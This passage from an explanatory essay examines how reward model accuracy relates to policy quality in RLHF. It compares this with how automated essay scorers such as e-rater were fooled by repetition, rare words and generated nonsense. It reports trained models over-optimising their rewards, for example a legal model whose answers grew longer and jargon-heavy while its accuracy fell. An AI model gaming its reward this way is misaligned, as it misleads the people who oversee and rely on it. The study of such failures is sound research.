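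The higher accuracy in the low region doesn't show that rubrics judge poor responses better, either. An untrained model's responses probably vary more in quality, so the two responses in a pair would differ more and be easier to rank.

The results also leave it unclear which region's accuracy improved the policies. In all three fields, win rates rose from the top of the table to the bottom. Accuracy in each region follows the same order except for one swap between neighbours, which gives both regions a rank correlation of 0.9 with the win rates. In two comparisons, accuracy rose in one region and fell in the other. One great pair gave higher accuracy than one good pair in the high region, lower accuracy in the low region and a better policy in every field, which fits the theorem. Four diverse pairs also gave a better policy than four great pairs in every field, but with lower accuracy in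 the high region and higher accuracy in the low region. These differences in accuracy, from 0.9 to 3.6 points, are small for samples of 1,000 pairs. Nobody tested four good pairs, so the extra rounds of revision may also explain some of the improvement.

Here too, "high" quality is relative to the policy being trained. By the end of training, the best finance policy won half its comparisons with Qwen3-8B, so responses of that quality had become ordinary for it.

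Longer training runs on health and finance led to over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while quality falls. Policies trained on the first rubrics, or on rubrics revised with a single pair, peaked early and declined quickly. Policies trained on rubrics revised with four diverse pairs began to decline only late in training. The theorem predicts this pattern for errors at the top of the range.

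### A judge that also wrote the rubrics

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics, supplied the preferences used to measure their accuracy, and chose the winners in the final comparison of policies. Zhang and colleagues deliberately used the same model for all three roles. If the rubric writer and the final judge had different preferences, a policy could lose because of that mismatch rather than because its rubric was poor.

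The design can therefore show that rubrics that capture more of a judge's preferences produce policies the judge prefers, but not that people would prefer them too. If GPT-4.1 overvalues long, tidy answers, its rubrics may reward them, and the resulting policy would count as an improvement in the final comparison. Using a single model as the judge also leaves out disagreement between people, which may be most common on middling responses.

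The same study contains an example of this risk. The researchers trained ordinary reward models on GPT-4.1's choices between pairs of health answers, then used each reward model to train a policy. They scored the policies on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria curated by experts.

| Source of the training pairs | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
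| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Adding Gemini's answers raised the win rate but not the medical score. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features that an LLM judge favors. Training only on Gemini's answers lowered both measures, so better examples don't always produce a better reward model.

The rubrics did better on this check. The HealthBench score rose from 0.300 with the first rubric to 0.351 with the last, and the score on a similar finance test rose from 0.269 to 0.302. These gains are the best signs that the rubrics improved the policy itself, not just GPT-4.1's opinion of it, although neither test measures which answers people prefer.

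### Counting only the errors likely to do harm

Shang and colleagues used their theory, in which errors among low-scoring responses are usually benign, to devise a new measure of accuracy. For each pair, let r_preferred and r_rejected be the reward model's scores, and let v be the policy's average reward on that prompt, which they estimated from ten sampled responses. Then

harm-aware accuracy = share of pairs in which r_rejected < max(r_preferred, v)

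Suppose the policy's average reward is 2.0 and the reward model scores four pairs.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 | Right | Right |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | Wrong | Right |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2.5 | 3.0 | Wrong | Wrong |

Ordinary accuracy is 25% and harm-aware accuracy is 50%. Harm-aware accuracy counts the second pair as right because the rejected response scores below the policy's average, so training would make it less likely anyway. But if the preferred response in that pair is excellent, its score of 0.5 means training will make it less likely too, a harmful error that the measure doesn't count.

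Harm-aware accuracy leaves out mistakes among low-scoring responses, but it combines the middle and top of the range, so it can't show which of the two matters more.

To test the measure, the researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using a policy gradient method and prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. Its scores determined which response in each test pair counted as better and how well each language model performed before and after training.

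Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version of either measure reached a rank correlation of 0.4 with the gain in the main tests, and some correlations were negative. For Llama 3.2 3B, choosing the reward model with the highest ordinary accuracy would have given 74% of the largest possible gain, while choosing by harm-aware accuracy would have selected the best reward model. For OLMo 2 1B, choosing by ordinary accuracy would have given 84% of the largest possible gain, and choosing by harm-aware accuracy 78%.

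The next table shows how two of the reward models changed each policy's true reward. The InternLM2 model agreed with ArmoRM on 82.8% of pairs, and the Gemma model, the least accurate of the 13, on 77.8%.

| Language model | Trained with InternLM2 1.8B | Trained with RM-Gemma-2B | Best of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.22 | +0.33 | +0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.95 | +0.40 | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.28 | +0.28 | +0.28 |
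| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.97 | +2.01 | +2.26 |

The InternLM2 reward model gave the best results for OLMo but very poor results for two of the other policies. The failure wasn't specific to ArmoRM, the first judge, because a GPT model acting as a second judge preferred the trained Llama 3.2 1B to its untrained version in only 0.9% of comparisons. The policy probably moved towards responses that the reward model overrated and that rarely appeared in the test pairs. Measuring accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can't detect such errors, whatever quality band they fall in.

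Weak correlations are also to be expected statistically, because the 13 accuracies lay between 77.8% and 86.4% and each came from only 500 pairs, with a margin of error of about three points. The ceiling of 0.4 also depends on which model stands in for the true reward. When the researchers replaced ArmoRM with a Skywork reward model and retested Llama 3.2 1B, the rank correlations from their published figures were about 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy. However, five of the 13 reward models tested were also from the Skywork family, and they took the top five places for both harm-aware accuracy and gain, so their resemblance to the new stand-in explains some of the higher correlation.

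### Credit for partly correct responses

Shang and colleagues also directly tested whether rewarding mediocre responses can limit how much a policy improves. They added two instructions to each prompt, such as "the response must start with a verb", and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO under two reward schemes. The first gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed, and the second gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

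The two rewards differ only on partly correct responses. With partial credit, a response that follows only the easier instruction gets a reward of 0.5, so the policy may stop improving at that point and rarely produce a response that follows both.

This happened when the policy was initially much more likely to follow one instruction than the other. With the all-or-nothing reward, the policy could learn to follow both. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, either reward generally worked. Results were similar with a Llama model and an OLMo model.

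But the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable. In the setting where it had the advantage, the policy learned both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. A policy that almost never follows both instructions gets a reward of 0 nearly every time, so it has little to learn from. With some other pairs of instructions, the all-or-nothing reward failed, while under partial credit the policy learned both quickly, even though one was much easier than the other.

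The researchers tried several pairs of instructions and reported those that showed representative behaviour, so the experiment shows that partial credit can cause a stall, but not how often. They also cite a study by Sun and colleagues, who found that starting with partial credit and switching later to all-or-nothing rewards worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout, for tasks that the policy almost never completed at first.

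These rewards came from rules that a program could check, so the experiment provides little evidence about disagreement between reward models and people. It does show that the score given to a middling response can change what a policy learns, even when the reward ranks every fully correct response first.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Human votes provide a more direct test of whether accuracy predicts the quality of a trained policy. Frick and colleagues picked nine reward models, mostly high scorers on an earlier benchmark called RewardBench, and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Before this training, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The response with the highest reward became the preferred one in a training pair, and another chosen at random became the rejected one. The researchers then trained each copy with direct preference optimisation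 (DPO), which uses fixed pairs and doesn't score any new responses.

Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes between these nine policies and three untrained models. Five of the policies scored higher than the untrained Llama 3.1 8B, and four scored slightly lower. The best policy scored 38 points above Llama, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against it.

Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted these ratings better than any other measure in the researchers' benchmark, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures somewhat overstates its correlation. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings, but the researchers chose mostly models with high scores, which left little range for a positive correlation to appear.

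The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest prompt categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area. The categories were subjects such as coding and mathematics, not bands of quality, so the result doesn't show that a weakness on middling responses would matter similarly.

In most of the *RewardBench 2* benchmark (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. The researchers compared two uses of reward models. They first used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on seven tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Average benchmark scores correlated with average scores on these tests at 0.87, partly because the reward models varied widely.

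Seventeen reward models were each used to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but above a certain level, extra accuracy made little difference. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged about 60.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy much. These came from a different line of models than the policy or were trained on different prompts from the policy's. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning.

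Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n selection, changes the responses that the reward model scores, so its accuracy on earlier responses becomes less predictive. That may explain why benchmark scores predicted the results of best-of-n selection much better than those of reinforcement learning.

### Clear and close comparisons

Developers can also choose which comparisons a reward model learns from. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained four reward models, each on 2,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. One model learned from the comparisons with the highest agreement between judges, one from those with the lowest, one from an even mixture of agreement levels, and one from a random selection.

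On a random set of test comparisons, the reward model trained on the mixture was the most accurate and the one trained on the lowest-agreement data was clearly the worst. The researchers also compared each reward model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table gives Kendall rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
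|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The results for low agreement were poor because a single vote on such a comparison can be no better than chance. On one pair of summaries, for example, 22 judges split 11 to 11. The other differences are less certain, because chance differences between samples of 2,000 comparisons may be as large as the effects of agreement. The random selection and the mixture had nearly the same spread of agreement, yet their correlations for consistency were 0.69 and 0.35.

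The researchers then trained a small summarising model with each reward model. The mixture gave the best results before over-optimisation began, and low agreement gave the worst. High agreement gave worse results than its accuracy would suggest, with no improvement on two of the three measures. All three measures were versions of ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, so they are weak evidence about what readers would prefer.

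Gooding and Mansoor think that judges agree most on pairs where one summary is much better, and that a reward model trained only on those pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. Their experiment varied agreement, and probably the quality gap too, but didn't control how good the summaries were, so it can't show whether comparisons between middling summaries are especially useful or harmful.

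Meta's researchers wrote that a reward model's accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving their chatbot, but they didn't test this by training policies on reward models that differed only in that accuracy. The claim is plausible because choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses lowers quality only slightly. Their helpfulness reward model was wrong on 19% of the clearest pairs and 45% of near-ties. If the two responses typically differed by 3 points in the clearest pairs and 0.3 points in near-ties, on a ten-point scale, the average loss would be about 0.6 points per clear pair and 0.1 points per near-tie.

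On those figures, near-ties would have to be more than four times as common as clear pairs to do as much harm in total. That can happen as a policy improves and its responses become more alike. Meta's claim is also about the gap in quality between responses, while the theorem behind the rubric experiment is about how good the responses are, so both can be right. For example, a reward model that ranks a padded, mediocre response above an excellent one makes an error on a clear pair and at the top of its own scale.

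### Damage to the middle band alone

None of these experiments trained a language model on a learned reward that had been made wrong only in the middle band. Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of only the best or only the worst responses, and they did this in calculations, not training runs. The partial-credit experiment comes closest, but it gave all partly correct responses the same reward as failures instead of putting them in the wrong order.

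The votes on Chatbot Arena also could not have revealed much harm from misordering the responses in the middle of the ranking. Frick and colleagues built each training pair by taking the response with the highest reward as the preferred one and a response from a random place in the ranking as the rejected one. A reward model that picked the same best response but shuffled the other 15 would, on average, have produced the same training data.

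A direct test would be to take an accurate reward, shuffle its scores within one third of the policy's responses at a time, and train a policy on each version. The effect of shuffling the middle third may be too small to measure easily. Under the exponential formula, shuffling the middle third at β = 0.5 would lower the win rate against the starting policy by only about half a percentage point, and detecting that would take roughly 125,000 independent comparisons for each trained policy. Shuffling the top third at β = 0.1 would lower the win rate by nearly 8 points, which about 320 comparisons could detect.

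An LLM judge or a simulated true reward could supply that many comparisons far more cheaply than human voters. The test should also include the more damaging errors, in which the reward model scores a few middling responses above the best ones.

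## Gaming by test takers and by trained models

A machine's agreement with human readers on ordinary essays doesn't show how it will score essays written to get a high mark. Good writers usually know more rare words, so a machine that counts rare words will agree fairly well with human readers as long as people write normally. If test takers memorise a list of rare words and scatter them through weak essays, this raises the count without improving the essays. The earlier agreement figures don't apply to these essays, because the sample used to measure agreement contained few or none of them. A reward model has the same problem once training leads a policy to produce responses unlike those on which developers measured the reward model's accuracy.

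### The e-rater challenge

For *Stumping e-rater®*, a 2001 study by Powers, Burstein and colleagues, ETS invited people to try to fool e-rater. The 27 participants included linguistics professors, students and ETS's own writing specialists. Each received two GRE questions and a description of how e-rater worked, including cue words it looked for. For each question, the researchers asked for one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer was trying to do, also scored the essays from 1 to 6.

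The writers submitted 63 essays and predicted the direction of e-rater's error for 54 of them. The table compares e-rater's score with the readers' average.

| Writer's aim | Essays | Error in that direction | One point or more | Two points or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score too high | 30 | 26 | 20 | 8 |
| Score too low | 24 | 10 | 6 | 3 |

Three essays scored at least three points too high. Errors of half a point may be due to chance, since the two readers gave different scores to almost half of the essays.

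Pushing a score up was clearly easier than pushing it down, probably because anyone can add the features that e-rater counts. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times, with or without small changes. Rambling or illogical essays also scored too high if they used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. To get an undeserved low score, a writer has to write a good essay that lacks the usual signs of one. According to NCTE's summary, the essays that managed this had subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. Part of the difference may also come from e-rater's general tendency to overrate this set of essays, which would raise one success rate and lower the other.

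E-rater was within one point of a reader on about 65% of these essays, compared with 93% in the earlier study of ordinary GRE essays. The two readers were still within one point of each other on 92%, down from 99%. The readers' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other but only at about 0.4 with e-rater's. Range restriction can't explain the low correlation with e-rater, because the readers' scores were widely spread.

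### Nonsense essays and random answers

In 2014, Les Perelman and three students built a program that turns up to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports the scores that the program's essays received on a GRE practice website that used e-rater. Of 38 essays, 16 received the top score of 6 and none scored below 4. All but two of the 16 had between 950 and 999 words. The paper separately mentions another essay, not counted among the 38, that received a 0. The website called it off topic or otherwise unscorable, and also too long to score accurately.

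ETS researchers repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018). They generated 106,239 essays on 100 questions from five exam tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version gave many of them a 3 on three of the tasks, but its scores were still far too high.

Their analysis helps to explain why. On e-rater's measure of vocabulary, the nonsense essays' values didn't overlap with those of genuine essays that had received similar scores. E-rater adds up weighted features, so a very high value for vocabulary raises the score even if no genuine essay has had such a value. The developers had fitted the weights to genuine essays, so they couldn't tell from those essays whether the weights would hold for such extreme values.

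Milder tricks seem to have less effect. According to Cahill and colleagues, a 2014 study by Bejar and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same score. Perelman objects that this is only ten words in a 200-word essay, so a student with a longer memorised list might gain more. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) lists another common student trick, "shell language", which is ready-made wording that introduces claims and arguments without adding any.

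Machines that score short factual answers can be even easier to fool. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, created 25,000 fake answers to the ten short-answer questions from the Hewlett competition. The fake answers, which should all score 0, included random letters or words, lists of relevant nouns, and correct answers with the words shuffled.

Of the two scorers tested, one looked for patterns of letters and words, and the other was a neural network. The neural network did better on real answers, with a kappa of 0.77 against 0.67, but it rejected only 53% of the fake answers, while the simpler scorer rejected 77%. Higher agreement on real answers therefore doesn't guarantee better resistance to fake ones, though two scorers aren't enough to show that more accurate scorers are generally easier to fool.

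Each scorer gave credit to more than 90% of the random-letter answers on the question where it did worst. The simpler scorer gave full marks to the string in the study's title, partly because the string contains "kg", which is common in correct answers to a chemistry question.

### Filters and human readers

Testing companies use filters to catch essays that a machine is likely to misjudge. Powers and colleagues note that after the e-rater challenge, ETS added flags that send repetitive essays straight to human raters. Perelman lists other ETS filters for essays that are off topic, copy the question, are too short or too long, or have a structure the program can't analyse.

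The ETS collection that summarises the challenge includes a chapter by Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues on how such filters performed on GRE essays from 2006 and 2007. The filters caught 96% of the essays that humans had scored 0 on one type of question, and 93% on the other. Only about 1% and 3% of essays needed an extra human score as a result. But humans usually give a 0 to essays that are off topic or not a real attempt, so these rates don't show how well the filters catch a skilled attempt to cheat.

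Cahill and colleagues trained a new filter on nonsense and genuine essays. It separated the two perfectly in a test on 41,260 essays, and flagged only 90 of 434,656 essays from real exams. Perelman replies that the filter solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student could use the generator in an exam. Perelman also thinks the filter would miss essays by students coached to inflate their writing with long, rare words. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that essays containing only some nonsense may be harder to identify.

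Stricter filters make honest students lose marks. Ding and colleagues found that a filter meant to reject answers made up mostly of non-words also rejected 3.6% of real answers. Another filter, which in effect rejected any answer containing a word absent from the training answers, rejected more than half of the real answers. Adding shuffled answers to the training data, with a score of 0, gave the best compromise for the simpler scorer, but that scorer still accepted some fake answers and became slightly less accurate on real ones.

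Developers also argue that a human reader would catch these essays. Cahill and colleagues point out that in high-stakes exams such as the GRE, an essay goes to further human raters if e-rater's score is much higher than the first human's, and ETS usually discards the e-rater score. Under the system that Ramineni and colleagues describe, a difference of more than half a point led to a second human reading, and the final score was the average of the two human scores, so a high e-rater score would not raise a nonsense essay's final score.

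ETS chose this cautious system partly because e-rater overrated essays from China, by as much as 0.60 standard deviations on one type of question. ETS researchers quoted by Perelman suggest that some test takers there had memorised long passages at coaching schools. Human raters may mark such an essay down for being somewhat off topic, while e-rater rewards its grammar and structure.

The developers' reply is convincing only for exams in which a person reads every essay. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani cite the Pearson Test of English as an exam that uses machine scores alone. They accept that developers can never anticipate every trick, and say this is one reason standardised tests often use a human rater as well. Sending only low-confidence answers to people, as Texas does, would miss essays that the machine confidently overrates, unless a random check happened to include them. In reinforcement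 learning, people normally read very few of the responses that the reward model scores.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) ran the best-known experiments on over-optimisation in language models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because people could not have rated responses from every stage of so many training runs. They used the gold model to label the better response in each pair, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

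Their main chart, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces, plots both scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy. The proxy score keeps rising. The gold score rises with it at first, then levels off and falls. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score well:

best-of-n selection: gain = d(α − βd)

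reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at the start, and β how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. Both depend on the proxy. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n selection gives the largest gain at d = 2.5. The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching that point takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain would disappear at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples.

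Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed more improvement before the gold score fell. A KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback can slow over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

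*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the gold score came from another reward model, so conclusions about real systems are uncertain. The gold model also labelled the training pairs consistently, whereas human judges disagree with each other and have biases. The experiments show how an imperfect copy of a judge breaks down under optimisation, but the judge's score might peak earlier or later if the judges were people.

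Bai and colleagues used a simpler check in 2022. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised policies against one model and scored the responses with the other. The two scores agreed closely early in training, but at higher rewards the second model gave lower scores than the first. Larger reward models were more robust.

This test detects errors specific to one half of the data. If the crowdworkers rated long answers too generously, both reward models would probably learn the same bias and their scores would rise together. The gap between the scores therefore probably understates how far the reward has moved from true quality.

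### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments show the same effect with other kinds of reward, including the rubrics that Zhang and colleagues used in their longer training runs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical rubrics and tested on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical questions. The rubric score and the test score rose together until about step 240, when the rubric score was roughly 60% and the test score roughly 31%. By step 600, the rubric score had risen to 72% but the test score had fallen to about 28%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the test score fell 22 points from its peak.

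The medical test score fell while the rubric score was still rising, which is evidence of over-optimisation. The gap between the two scores does not show this by itself, because they come from different questions and the test may be harder.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger failure in a model trained with GRPO on legal questions. Its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The paper describes the behaviour as strategic abstention, so some of the answers counted as wrong may not have committed to a conclusion.

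Accuracy was already falling in the first tenth of the 476 training steps.

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33% |

Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 10 or 11 points, but accuracy had fallen by much more than that by the end of training, so the decline was real.

Khalaf and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), identify four possible patterns when a system selects among a model's samples. True quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A flawed reward needn't cause any decline, for example when every score is too high by the same amount.

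Accuracy on ordinary test data can also mislead researchers who compare reward models. The 2026 survey describes experiments with reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a judgement. These models consistently did better on validation data than models that answered immediately, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers trained policies against the reward models.

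### One essay or many samples

A test taker usually submits one essay and can't see the machine's score before submitting it. Training is like writing many essays, scoring them all and keeping whatever scores well. Random variation will eventually produce a response that exploits a flaw in the reward model, even if the policy starts with no information about that flaw.

In an example from Gans, a policy writes one of three responses, and the reward is 60% true quality and 40% a feature unrelated to quality.

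| Response | Probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Adequate | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Overrated | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different responses drawn from this policy, which would be an excellent result on most benchmarks. The next table shows the results of using the same reward model for best-of-n selection.

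| Samples per prompt | Overrated response chosen | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Selecting from four samples mostly replaces adequate responses with good ones, but selecting from 100 nearly always yields the overrated response, and the result is much worse than a single sample. Reinforcement learning can go further, because the policy writes the overrated response more often each time training rewards it.

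Test takers can search for a scorer's errors together, though much more slowly than a policy in training. Perelman argues that test preparation companies know e-rater's weaknesses and teach students to exploit them. A student who follows their advice benefits from other people's attempts, as a policy benefits from its own earlier samples. But each attempt takes a student time and perhaps requires an exam fee, and a human reader may still see the essay.

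### The true quality of overrated responses

The studies of essay scoring mostly found overrated work at the bottom of the quality range, but their designs made this likely. Perelman's essays were meaningless, and every answer that Ding and colleagues generated was meant to be wrong. In the e-rater challenge, the maximum score was 6, so only essays with a human average of 3 or less could score at least three points too high.

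Of the 90 real exam essays that the nonsense filter flagged, human raters had called 58 unscorable or given them a 0, given 31 a score of 1, and given one a score of 2. But the filter picked these essays because they resembled the generator's nonsense, whether or not e-rater had overrated them. The memorised essays from China may be closer to the middle of the range, since ETS researchers suggested that human raters gave them relatively low scores but not 0, though the researchers didn't sort those essays by quality.

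None of the experiments on trained models sorted the overrated responses by human-rated quality. They mostly report averages or the share of correct answers. The medical model's average could have fallen because many responses became slightly worse or because a few became very bad. The legal model's answers were only right or wrong, so they have no middle range of quality.

Most overrated responses could be of middling quality even if the reward model is more likely to overrate a bad one. Suppose 80% of a policy's responses are middling, 10% are bad and 10% are excellent. If the reward model scores one middling response in 1,000 and one bad response in 200 above all the excellent ones, about 62% of these errors involve middling responses, because the policy writes eight times as many middling responses as bad ones.

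To measure this, researchers could draw several hundred responses to each prompt and have people rate the ones with the highest reward without seeing the reward. People would also need to rate a random sample of responses to the same prompts, to show how often the reward model overrates a response in each band. Repeating this at several stages of training would show whether the overrated responses come from a different band as the policy changes.
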